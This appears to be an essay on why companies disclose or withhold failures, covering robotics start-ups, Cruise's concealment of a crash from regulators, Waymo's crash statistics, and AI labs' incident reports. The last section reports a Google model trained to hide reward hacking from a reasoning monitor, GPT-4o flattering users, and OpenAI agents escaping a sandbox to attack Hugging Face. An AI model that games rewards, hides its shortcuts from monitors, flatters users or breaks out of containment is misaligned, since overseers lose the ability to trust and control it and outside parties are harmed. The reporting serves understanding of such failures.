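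This resembles the newsletter's argument that labs should help the whole field reach its goals sooner, but it also suits Physical Intelligence's business. The company wants other firms to build the robots and find the customers. If more of those firms are used to controlling robots with models like π0, Physical Intelligence has more potential buyers. In Bostrom's terms, a popular free model raises the value of whatever the company sells next.

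Partners also supply data. Weave, which runs laundry-folding robots in San Francisco, found that adding its recordings to π0.6's training cut repeated missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by half. Physical Intelligence never released π0.6's weights, so a company doesn't need to release weights to get this kind of help. The earlier releases may have attracted such partners, although neither Weave nor Ultra cites them as a reason for working with Physical Intelligence.

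Recruitment is probably another motive, but that is the newsletter's inference, and the founders don't mention it in the interview or the launch posts. The company has grown. The π0 paper had 24 authors, and the π0.7 paper, 18 months later, had 87, including 21 of the original 24. Part of the increase may be because the later paper credits robot operators and technicians as well as researchers. Continued authorship is also only a rough sign that someone still works there. Still, the company seems to have kept most of its first team even though rivals could read exactly who had done what, whereas Google eventually lost all eight of the transformer paper's authors.

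### Funding and deployments at other labs

| Company | Latest reported valuation | Sales or deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | $11.5 billion earlier in 2026; in talks at about $20 billion in October | No revenue; models running on partners' robots |
| Skild | $14 billion in January 2026 | Sales at a rate of more than $100 million a year by September |
| Generalist | $2 billion in June 2026 | No comparable figure |
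| Figure | $39 billion in 2025 | About 150 robots shipped by then |
| Tesla's Optimus | Part of a public company | Effectively no useful factory work as of January 2026 |

The figures for Physical Intelligence and Skild come from *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report on the funding talks. *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence* (Dotson, 2026) covers Generalist.

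Openness hasn't prevented Physical Intelligence from raising money. But investors have also paid high prices for more secretive companies, and Skild already has substantial sales. K-Scale Labs was more open than any of them and ran out of money. There are too few companies to separate the effect of openness from the effects of famous founders, different products or good timing. Figure builds whole robots, while Physical Intelligence sells only the software. The valuations also date from different months in a fast-rising market, and nobody seems to have published hiring and departure figures for these labs comparable to those for DeepMind.

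Bloomberg's sources said that the company's new hosted service, which keeps the weights private, had increased investors' interest in the latest round. This is some evidence against openness as the attraction, but investors may have cared more about the company having a first product than about whether the weights were private. The service's early users may also have found the company through its free models, in which case openness helped indirectly.

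### The Genesis AI backlash

Physical Intelligence names Google's Gemma 3 as the starting point for π0.7 in its papers and identifies the robot arms and grippers it used. In May 2026 Genesis AI faced a backlash for being less clear about the Chinese manufacturer behind the robot hands in its piano-playing video. Part of the problem was the name "Genesis Hand 1.0", but *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #6* recounts that the company also discussed the device's engineering in a blog post and called itself "full stack" on Twitter, which suggests that it makes both hardware and software.

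Genesis got into trouble for what it left out, so this backlash was not a drawback of openness. One sentence naming the manufacturer would probably have prevented most of the complaints. Rivals could then have bought the same hand, and investors who wanted a company that made its own hardware might have been less impressed. But the secret was unlikely to last, because anyone who recognised the hand in the video could work out where it came from.

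But outsiders have no video in which to spot a failed training run, so a lab that says nothing about one will probably never face a backlash, unless it has claimed that its method always works. Labs therefore have a strong selfish reason to be honest about things that outsiders can easily check, and a much weaker one to disclose research that failed. The newsletter doesn't report that Genesis lost any customers or investors over the episode, so even that omission may have done the company little harm.

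### Signs of closing in 2026

The newsletter expected Physical Intelligence to become more secretive as it approached a product, and the company has at least stopped releasing its best models. It released π0's weights about three months after announcing the model. In October 2026, eleven months after the company announced π\*0.6, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) still linked to open versions of only π0 and π0.5. The company offered its newest models through an API, which lets customers upload recordings, adapt a model and run it on the company's computers.

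Physical Intelligence still says it wants to give people wide access to its models. It argues that robotic surgery, construction and warehouse work each need an entire company, and that none of these companies should have to solve the basic problem from scratch. It also says it learns more as people use its models more. It can learn more from a hosted service than from a download, because someone who runs π0 privately may never report what went wrong. But a hosted service also lets the company charge for use and keeps outsiders from examining the model's internals.

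Hosting also makes practical sense. π0.7 needs a powerful NVIDIA chip to run, and the model that draws its target pictures uses four more. Many small robot makers would rather rent that equipment than buy it. This explains why the company offers a service, but not why it withholds the weights from those who could run them. Hosting also means that a robot can fail because of its network connection, and the company admits in its launch post that some early users had connection trouble.

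Physical Intelligence is still partly open. The π0.7 paper gives enough detail on training for a well-equipped rival to attempt something similar, including how often the team hid each part of the prompt from the model. In June 2026, RepoPilot's *Onboarding* (2026) counted 20 active contributors to openpi and found changes made two days earlier. The October launch post, by contrast, shows the work of nearly twenty partner companies mostly through short videos. If the company announces its next model with similar videos and no paper, outsiders will lose the success rates and ablations as well as the weights.

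## K-Scale Labs: an open-source robot maker that ran out of money

K-Scale Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, tried to sell a humanoid robot whose designs anyone could download. It was more open than Physical Intelligence and had far less money. It closed in November 2025, and about four months later its former chief operating officer, Rui Xu, published a postmortem. K-Scale's founder had answered strangers' questions about the business online, so outsiders can compare what the company disclosed before it failed with Xu's later account.

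### What K-Scale built and published

The founder, Ben Bolte, had worked on self-driving software at Tesla. In July 2025 he wrote on the technology forum Hacker News that he had started K-Scale because he wanted a humanoid robot to experiment with, and the cheapest one then cost more than $50,000. He thought he could build one for about $10,000. The first version took about two months to make with 3D printers and parts from Amazon and Alibaba, and it could do little more than stand and wave.

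*Your Personal Open-Source Humanoid Robot for $8,999* (Mo, 2025), a talk by a K-Scale engineer, introduced two later robots. K-Bot was 4 feet 11 inches tall, with an aluminium body and walking software trained in simulation. Z-Bot was about a foot and a half tall and ran the same software. Mo promised to publish everything needed to build them, including parts lists, mechanical and electronic designs, software and AI models. He estimated that a few hundred people had already built a 3D-printed version of Z-Bot.

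K-Scale released its software before its hardware designs. In *K-Scale Labs* (rbanffy, 2025), a Hacker News discussion from May, a reader complained that the folders for the robots were empty. Bolte replied that the company had properly released only its software so far. By 16 October, the full hardware and software design was on GitHub, as Albertson (2025) told fellow hobbyists in *k-bot teardown*.

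Deep Tech Week's *K-Scale Labs* lists K-Bot's licences as CERN-OHL-S for hardware and GPL v3 for software. Both let anyone use the work but require people who distribute a modified version to publish their changes. A competitor could therefore study K-Bot but couldn't legally sell an improved copy and keep the improvements secret.

Bolte had commercial reasons for openness. Suppliers could read the design and work out which parts to offer, and manufacturers could adapt it to their own production. He also thought developers would prefer a robot they could modify, and that families wouldn't trust one whose software they couldn't inspect.

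### Orders, money and refunds

K-Scale sold the basic K-Bot for $8,999, which Bolte said in May was a bit above cost. In July he told readers that humanoids were "mostly useless right now". Buyers could choose a "Full Autonomy" option, which included free hardware and software upgrades until the robot could work entirely by itself. One reader compared this to Tesla selling self-driving software years before it was ready. Bolte replied that K-Scale was publishing everything partly so that customers could see what they were paying for.

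Mo reports on his website that the robot still drew more than 150 preorders worth over $2 million, while a company profile published with his talk says there were more than 130. These figures imply an average order of roughly $13,000 to $15,000, so many customers presumably paid for extras. That average may be why some reports give the robot's price as $15,000.

According to the Taiwanese news site cnyes, K-Scale raised about $4 million in February 2025 at a valuation of about $50 million, and another $250,000 in April. Nico reports in *The Open-Source Robot*, an issue of the start-up newsletter Failory, that Bolte expected to raise $10–15 million more after the launch. This Series A (usually a start-up's first large funding round) never closed. K-Scale was eventually down to about $400,000, enough for barely a month. Nico dates this to October 2024 but must mean 2025, because K-Bot launched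 in July 2025. If K-Scale spent the rest of its 2025 investment in about nine months, it was spending a little over $400,000 a month.

Five robots had reached customers by October 2025. In November, Bolte emailed investors that the company was closing. He also told customers on Discord that K-Scale could not deliver the remaining robots and would refund their deposits. Robots and Startups' *1X, K-Scale, Gradient etc. Are humanoids ready for roll out?* reports that the refunds were under way, and commends Bolte for stopping while he could still pay staff and early customers. It isn't clear whether everyone got their money back. Customers had probably paid only part of the price in advance, since K-Scale could not have refunded $2 million out of $400,000.

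In his farewell note, Bolte released all the company's remaining hardware and software designs under open licences. This may have added little for anyone who wanted to build a K-Bot, because Albertson had found its full design online weeks earlier.

### Rui Xu's account

Xu (2026), in *6 lessons I learned watching a robotics startup die from the inside*, blames K-Scale's failure on engineering and management decisions. Xu had worked on hardware at companies including Intel, Xiaomi and Amazon before joining K-Scale to run its supply chain and product operations.

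His first complaint concerns end stops, pieces of metal that prevent a robot's joint from turning too far. K-Scale's staff spent a long time debating whether to include them. Opponents argued that the AI should learn the joints' limits, and that the stops added cost and weight. Xu replies that software that is right 99.99% of the time can still break a machine or injure someone. At 50 decisions a second, it would make a mistake about every three minutes. Xu doesn't say which side won.

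Bolte's public comments support Xu's description of a company that expected software to make up for cheap hardware. In May, Bolte described that as the plan. In July, he wrote that force sensors in the feet would probably help, but that K-Scale had left them out because the robot didn't need them in simulation. Competitors could therefore read about the approach months before the company closed, but not about the internal arguments it was causing.

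A rival could add end stops as soon as it read Xu's article. Experienced hardware engineers would include them anyway, so the warning is most useful to founders who come from software.

When Xu arrived, K-Scale had no manufacturers, payment terms, quality checks or shipping arrangements. He had to negotiate prices, minimum orders and schedules with several Chinese factories. Xu thinks a company's relationship with its manufacturer can determine whether its actuators (the motors that move the joints) are the right size or 2 mm off, and whether a unit costs $800 or $2,400. A rival could learn from his account to start working with manufacturers early, but Xu names no factories, so the rival would still have to do the same work. A list of suppliers with their prices and defect rates would have been much more useful, though the suppliers might have objected.

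Xu also writes that no off-the-shelf actuator simply works for walking, and that every team building a legged robot designs custom hardware. Bolte had said in May that K-Scale used off-the-shelf components for "basically everything". Xu doesn't explain which parts caused trouble or how, though a rival choosing motors would want to know. K-Bot did eventually walk, so K-Scale's experience doesn't prove that standard parts can't work.

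Xu thinks the company's biggest mistake was spending months on walking. The robot still wasn't walking properly while competitors released demonstrations and the chance to raise money passed. He admits that the whole team, including himself, underestimated the problem. He writes that K-Scale's many GitHub projects looked like rapid progress from the outside, but the work was not converging on a robot that walked well.

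One reader of Bolte's July post couldn't find a video of K-Bot walking in the real world and doubted, based on its mechanical design, that it could walk reliably. By October the robot could apparently stand on grass and step to regain its balance when someone pushed it, according to Albertson.

Rivals can learn little from Xu's account of the walking problem because Xu doesn't say what the team tried or what finally worked. Some of this may be in K-Scale's public code, but an engineer would have to reconstruct it. Short conclusions like those Marin adds to its experiments would have saved that work.

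Deadlines were a running joke at K-Scale because the robot was always supposed to walk the following week. To meet them, engineers skipped proper reviews of AI-written code and installed sensors without calibrating them. The next demonstration then failed, and the deadline moved again. Xu adds that unrealistic dates damage a company's relationship with its manufacturer, which reserves factory time for it.

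Now that K-Scale has closed, this is mostly general management advice. While the company was still raising money, a competitor could have used the same information to recruit its tired engineers or persuade customers not to wait for its robots.

### Whether openness was to blame

Xu does not mention competitors copying K-Scale. Bolte had predicted in July that copying was a smaller risk than progressing too slowly, and he seems to have been right. Unitree, the strongest rival, had little need for K-Bot's designs. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026) reports that Unitree was already leading the humanoid market in 2025.

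Bolte gave a different explanation when K-Scale closed. Auki's *The effects of funding on the US & China's divergent robotics approaches* (2025) says he told the community that K-Scale couldn't find a lead investor, pay for the tooling needed for mass production, or match the scale of Chinese manufacturers. This is compatible with Xu's account, since a robot that walked sooner might have attracted an investor, and a company with more money could have survived the delay.

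Openness may still have made it harder to raise money, because investors could reasonably have wondered what K-Scale would sell that nobody else could. In May, a Hacker News reader asked Bolte what would protect the company from competitors. Bolte saw little lasting advantage in hardware and planned to charge "a lot of money" for software, such as a package that let the robot clean a house. But in July, when another reader asked whether K-Scale would also release its training data and model weights, he replied "of course". He was confident that a useful robot would make money somehow.

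Nico takes this view, arguing that open source builds a community but "isn't a business model". Auki argues that American investors favour closed robots that promise human-level intelligence, because a merely programmable robot would have to compete with China on price. Auki has a stake in open robots, since its technology lets machines from many companies share maps of physical places.

Neither account cites an investor who rejected K-Scale for being open. Some investors had funded it in February, when its plans were already public. Investors also had more ordinary reasons for caution. The venture capitalist Modar Alaoui recalls in *Silicon Valley summit offers rare insight into humanoid robots* (O'Brien, 2025) that investors long considered robots too complicated and too expensive to develop. A secretive company with K-Scale's costs and walking problems would probably have struggled too.

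K-Scale also benefited from being so public. After its first, limited launch, the vehicle maker Tao Motors got in touch, and a Tao subsidiary invested and agreed to help with manufacturing. About 5,000 people joined K-Scale's Discord community, but a team of about fifteen could use only so much free help. Bolte worried about getting drawn into coordinating casual contributors, and K-Scale had done little to update its list of paid tasks for outsiders.

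### Who used K-Scale's work

Two departing employees, Mo and Scott Carlson, started another humanoid robot company, Gradient Robotics, in September 2025. According to Robots and Startups, one of them wrote that Gradient had inherited K-Scale's "core engineering team" and would become "the open-source Unitree for America". Gradient could learn from K-Scale's failures by hiring the people who remembered them, much as Google's rivals could learn from Google's.

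Gradient's plans seem to have changed since. Built In's *Gradient Robotics* describes humanoids for data centres and factories, and Mo's website no longer presents the company as open-source.

K-Scale's small robot also survived. Mo writes that K-Scale partnered with JoyIn, a consumer robotics company, which launched the robot at the CES technology show. This was probably the M1, a small home humanoid that Zeroth Robotics (2026) announced there in January. But JoyIn was already K-Scale's partner, so the launch doesn't show that the final release of designs helped anyone without ties to K-Scale. There is no clear public example of another company building a product from those files, though hobbyists may be using them.

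### Telling people before or after the closure

In July, Bolte was frank about a weakness that all humanoid robots shared, so his frankness gave customers little reason to buy from someone else. News that K-Scale was running out of money would have been much more dangerous, because it could have scared off customers, factories, engineers and investors at once.

Bolte discussed selling K-Scale to 1X, another maker of humanoid robots, but cnyes reports that 1X wanted only a few key employees. He also approached The Bot Company, another robotics start-up, and got no response.

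Keeping quiet hurt other people. Someone who ordered a K-Bot in September could have spent the next two months planning a project around a robot that would never arrive. Mo calls the shutdown "abrupt and unexpected", although by then he had been building Gradient for about two months. Bolte's decision to stop with some money left gave customers less warning than a public account of the company's finances would have, but it improved their chance of a refund.

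K-Scale could have published its robots' walking problems without revealing how much money it had. Thousands of robot enthusiasts followed the company, and one of them might have known a solution. But investors would also have read about the problems while deciding whether to fund the Series A.

By March 2026, Xu's article could no longer scare anyone away from K-Scale or help save it. It may have helped Xu, who writes about hardware and shows in the article that he understands it. He also admits that he should have been firmer about the company's organisation and deadlines. In a comment below the article, Robbie Dickson, who has manufactured actuators for 25 years, called it the most honest postmortem he had read in robotics. Dickson, who sells precise hardware, agreed that companies undervalue it.

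Xu and Bolte each explain the failure in a way that fits their own job. Xu, who ran the hardware supply chain, blames the company's faith in software, while Bolte, who had to raise the money, points to investors and manufacturing costs. Xu gives few dates and no budgets, so readers can't tell how much of K-Scale's time and money went into making its robots walk.

Either explanation is hard to test against other companies. The technology news site The Information reported in 2025 that dozens of robotics start-ups had launched in the previous year, but few that fail publish anything like Xu's article. Suppose 80 of 100 start-ups keep missing deadlines, and half of the 100 fail for unrelated reasons. About 40 of the failed companies could truthfully describe missed deadlines, but so could about 40 of the survivors. If only the failed companies write postmortems, missed deadlines will appear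 to have caused the failures even though they made no difference.

Openness could similarly look more dangerous than it is, because open companies' failures are easier to see. K-Scale left behind public code, forum posts and a community that noticed when it closed, while a secretive start-up can disappear without outsiders learning what it tried.

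## Cruise and Waymo: withholding and publishing crash information

US regulators require companies that run driverless taxis to report crashes, so these companies have less choice about disclosure than K-Scale, which could decide for itself when to tell people that it was running out of money. Cruise, a San Francisco company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), lost its permission to run driverless cars in California in October 2023, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a woman along a street. It had failed to tell regulators clearly about the dragging. Its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes regular comparisons of its crash record with that of human drivers.

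### What the Cruise car did

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed what happened next. Its analysis is attached to an investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator.

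1. The car was travelling at about 19 miles an hour and had barely begun to brake when it hit the woman.
2. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the collision software relied on had a view of only her raised leg. The software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision.
3. After a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop. After a side collision, its program was to pull over to the outermost lane.
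4. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software didn't recognise this and the car set off again.
5. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour, before the software detected a mismatch in the rotation of its wheels and stopped it.

Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the woman either. But an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. The Nissan's driver was therefore mainly to blame for the collision, while the dragging was a failure of Cruise's technology.

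### What Cruise told regulators and reporters

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues in a message that the car had moved again after the impact. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise began briefing officials that day. The company planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and then wait for questions.

Cruise had to inform three main regulators. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle safety nationally, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission regulates paid rides.

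| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them on 3 October | When they received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video that kept cutting out; no mention of the dragging | The same afternoon |
| DMV | A video, though the two sides dispute which one; no mention of the dragging | 13 October |
| Utilities commission | A phone call that left out the dragging | 19 October |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, several times; Cruise confirmed the movement when officials asked | Cruise played it for them that afternoon |
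| Reporters | A clip that left out the dragging, and a statement that the car had stopped immediately | Never; Cruise described the dragging in a blog post on 24 October |

The California DMV (2023) says that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement from another agency. CalMatters (2023) reports that the California Highway Patrol, whose officers were also at the meeting, supported this account. Most of the Cruise staff who attended recalled playing the full video, though a bad internet connection interrupted it, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of the presenter's computer didn't settle the matter. But as Quinn Emanuel points out, Cruise should have explained the dragging aloud whichever video it played.

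Cruise's staff knew that the dragging was important. Notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing record a company lawyer's view that it was the "biggest issue candidly". Later that morning, a paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the written report that NHTSA required within a day. The same lawyer was among those who had to approve the report, which Cruise filed that afternoon without mentioning the dragging. A follow-up report a week later also left it out. Cruise corrected the record on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

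Early news stories had blamed the Cruise car for the whole crash and left out the Nissan, and Cruise executives were desperate to correct them. This helps to explain why they decided not to change their public statement when they learned about the dragging. They also thought that editing the statement would damage their credibility. Staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately. Forbes published a local politician's account of the dragging three days later.

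### Mistake or deception

Quinn Emanuel found many failures of leadership and judgement, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Cruise had sent the full video to NHTSA within hours and played it to city officials, which suggests it was not trying to hide the video from the DMV. But investigators heard second-hand that an employee had left the DMV meeting relieved that nobody had noticed the dragging.

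Quinn Emanuel didn't interview the regulators for its investigation. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's.

Ten months later, the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced a deal in which Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with an innocent mistake, and it is a good reason not to treat Quinn Emanuel's conclusion as final. However, the charge concerned the written report, whereas the law firm's defence of Cruise rested mostly on what happened at the briefings, and companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial.

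Cruise's intentions mattered less under California's rules for paid rides. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) explains that a company can break the rule against misleading the commission just by omitting essential facts. The commission also objected to Cruise's claim, in its 24 October blog post, that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators.

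### What the crash and the silence cost

| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2023 | NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians |
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| Late October 2023 | Cruise paused driverless rides in every city |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise filed a recall covering 950 cars |
| By January 2024 | The chief executive and 11 others had left, and Cruise had announced that it would cut 24% of its staff |
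| June 2024 | State fine of $112,500 |
| September 2024 | Federal civil penalty of $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Federal criminal fine of $500,000 |
| December 2024 | GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis |

Some of this would have happened even if Cruise had been completely open. It paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist (2024), and it would have had to fix the software anyway. An honest briefing might not have saved the testing permit either, because one of the DMV's two separate grounds for suspending it was that the car's behaviour made it an unreasonable risk to the public.

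Sharing everything with the California DMV at the start would probably have shortened Cruise's suspension. Within about a month of the crash, Cruise had a software update that would have kept the car still. By then it also had to explain to the DMV why it hadn't shared everything. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension. In its order on Cruise's other permit, which covered its public service, the DMV cited a rule against misrepresenting safety information.

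Cruise's fines were for withholding information, and they were small. The state fine was the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise did so (Claims Journal, 2024). The three fines add up to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the payment to the injured woman. GM had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. A company of that size could almost have ignored the fines if they had been the only penalty for concealment. Losing its permits and senior managers did Cruise far more damage.

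It is less clear that the concealment caused GM to give up. General Motors' *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024) attributes the decision to the time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market. Mathews (2024) recalls that for more than a year after the pause, GM's executives had insisted they were still committed to Cruise. Ford and Volkswagen shut down their self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022 without a comparable scandal, so GM might have reached the same decision anyway. But Cruise's long absence from the road must have made it harder to catch up with Waymo.

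Cruise later published Quinn Emanuel's findings, and the U.S. Attorney's Office listed this among its reasons for agreeing to a deal instead of prosecuting.

### How Waymo compares its cars with people

In November 2026, Fortune reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places.

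Waymo has explained its method in earlier editions of the analysis. It counts every crash in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault, and divides the total by the miles its cars drove without a person at the wheel. It calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and official traffic estimates for the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

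The comparison also raises the human crash figure, because people don't report every crash to the police. NHTSA has estimated that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. This adjustment favours Waymo, but it doesn't account for most of the difference. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes, of which the police record 68, and Waymo's cars have 18 over the same distance. Waymo's reduction is 82% with the adjustment and 74% without it.

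Waymo publishes a list of its crashes with the matching NHTSA report numbers, so outsiders can check whether any crashes are missing. They depend much more on Waymo for the mileage, and they can't see the recordings from its cars. Waymo also chooses the human benchmark, an average that includes people who drive drunk, tired or while texting. A comparison with careful, sober drivers would be less favorable to Waymo.

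The figures also can't yet show much about deaths. Driving in the United States results in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles of average driving would result in only about three. With so few deaths, one bad crash could greatly change the result.

### Waymo's failures in 2026

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't hurt anyone. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Fortune, Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so these incidents would not have affected its 82% figure.

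Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), and it didn't yet have a fix for one of them. Without freeways, its cars often couldn't take the quickest route across a large city, but a week after the ban they were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

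California treated Waymo much more gently than Cruise, but this is weak evidence that Waymo's openness protected it. Nobody was hurt in Waymo's freeway incident, while Cruise's car had dragged an injured woman. Waymo also had little chance to hide what happened, since the highway patrol was there. Its published record may have helped it keep its city service, but regulators could have reached the same decision without it.

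### When every company has to report

A robotaxi company that volunteered its crash reports while its rivals kept theirs private would look like the most dangerous one on the road. NHTSA removed much of this disadvantage in 2021 by ordering all the companies it named to report crashes involving automated driving. Bostrom's distinction between voluntary openness and a general rule suggests that a company loses much less by reporting if its competitors have to report as well.

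NHTSA's *Consent Order*, its 2024 settlement with Cruise, describes the rules at the time of the crash. A company had to report a serious crash within one day, update the report on the tenth day, and send further updates if it learned anything important. Each report needed a written account of events before, during and after the crash. Each day a company failed to comply counted as a separate violation.

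NHTSA has since relaxed the timetable through an amendment that took effect in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a driverless car's crash if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. They report less serious crashes monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000. More time may produce better reports, but it wouldn't have solved the problem at Cruise, whose engineers had worked out what happened almost 11 hours before the company filed its first report.

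The rules don't guarantee a full account either. When Cruise reviewed its older reports for the settlement, it added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes. California's rules also had a gap. The DMV required a written description of crashes during testing, but Cruise concluded this didn't apply to cars operating under its permit for public service, including the one that dragged the woman. It sent the DMV a form with only insurance information.

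Critics also complain that companies can ask NHTSA to keep the written account of a crash confidential as business information. Tesla did this for its robotaxi crashes in 2025, while Waymo's accounts were public. This brings back some of the disadvantage for more open companies that the order was supposed to remove, because reporters can describe a Waymo crash in much more detail than a Tesla one.

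Comparisons between companies can be unfair too. The order requires them to report crashes but not the miles they drive, so a company with a large fleet looks worse than one with a few cars. If one company has 50 crashes in 50 million miles and another has 5 in 1 million, the second has a tenth as many crashes but five times the crash rate. NHTSA's settlement required Cruise to report its mileage by zip code. If every company had to do the same and the results were published, readers could compare crash rates.

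### Why crash reports give little away

Exponent's analysis shows that a company can reveal a lot about a crash without helping a rival build a better car. The published version gives the car's speed to a tenth of a mile an hour and explains both the misclassified collision and the map error. Cruise blacked out the hardware and software versions and several tables of technical details. A competitor could use what remains to test whether its own cars would drive on with a person underneath, but would learn very little about how to make a car recognise pedestrians.

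A crash report therefore helps rivals mostly with safety, and the company that publishes it gives up little of its technical lead, though it can still lose customers. Cruise's executives decided not to correct their statement because they wanted to avoid more bad headlines, not because they worried about rivals copying them.

Crashes are also much harder to hide than failed research. This one had witnesses, left a trail of blood on the street and involved the police and fire departments. The DMV found out about the dragging from another agency. A robotaxi company needs regulators' permission to operate and can lose it within weeks if they stop believing its reports. A lab doesn't need a permit to train its next model, and even safety reports by language-model developers are largely voluntary.

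## Language-model labs that report their own safety failures

By August 2026, every major AI lab had reported a security incident involving its own models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Some of these incidents affected other companies, which might have noticed them on their own. Others happened entirely on a lab's own computers, and outsiders know about them only because the lab disclosed them.

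### Google's training accident

Labs check models' written reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to a good score. A model asked to fix a program might change the tests so that the broken program passes. If the model writes "I'll just edit the tests" in its reasoning, a monitor can catch the cheating.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a mistake in one of Google's training runs. Google wanted to penalise shortcuts in the model's work, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them.

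Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's full safety report:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Language about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The problem had probably grown, though anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought it had shrunk by more than half. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start without mentioning 11 of them. If the 26% increase means that it took 126 by the end, it left about 46 unmentioned, four times as many. It still mentioned the other 80, only 10% fewer than the original 89, so much of the 61% drop may have come from the model writing less about each shortcut.

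Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. The model in that run kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty taught the first model not to mention them. But the affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't show whether a released version of Gemini hides its shortcuts. The penalty also may not have caused the 26% increase, because models often discover more shortcuts as training continues.

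OpenAI had already warned publicly that this kind of training can teach a model to hide its intentions, and in 2024 it gave a similar reason for not training o1 to make its reasoning presentable. Google adds in its report that a lab can train a model this way by accident. A rival can check fairly quickly whether the software that scores its models has access to their reasoning. It can also look for shortcuts in the models' solutions instead of relying on the models to mention them.

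None of this would help a rival build a stronger model. The results don't reveal the model's size, its training data or how Google scores solutions. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's full safety report, reveals more in a different chapter, where Google concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated its AI research as a whole. A competitor deciding how fast to move would probably find that more useful than anything about the accident.

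### The flattering version of GPT-4o

An earlier OpenAI postmortem described a failure that anyone using ChatGPT could see. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter people and encourage their bad ideas. OpenAI started rolling back the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had trained an update with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the one that kept flattery in check. The update did well in standard tests and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

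Other labs could respond by testing for flattery and taking their testers' vague doubts more seriously. They also learned that OpenAI used customer ratings in training, but most of them would have thought of that themselves. OpenAI could hardly have denied the problem, since users were already sharing examples, but nobody forced it to explain the cause.

By July 2026, OpenAI was also describing failures that customers had never seen. It reported that a model designed to work alone for long periods had behaved badly during internal use, in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, created new tests based on the bad behaviour and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access.

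### OpenAI's pause in training

That same month, OpenAI had a much more serious incident. It tests its models in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents hacked their way out of one, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks.

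On 16 September, OpenAI announced a policy for reporting misbehaviour by its models and disclosed six more incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a case. OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which usually involve other organisations, can take longer.

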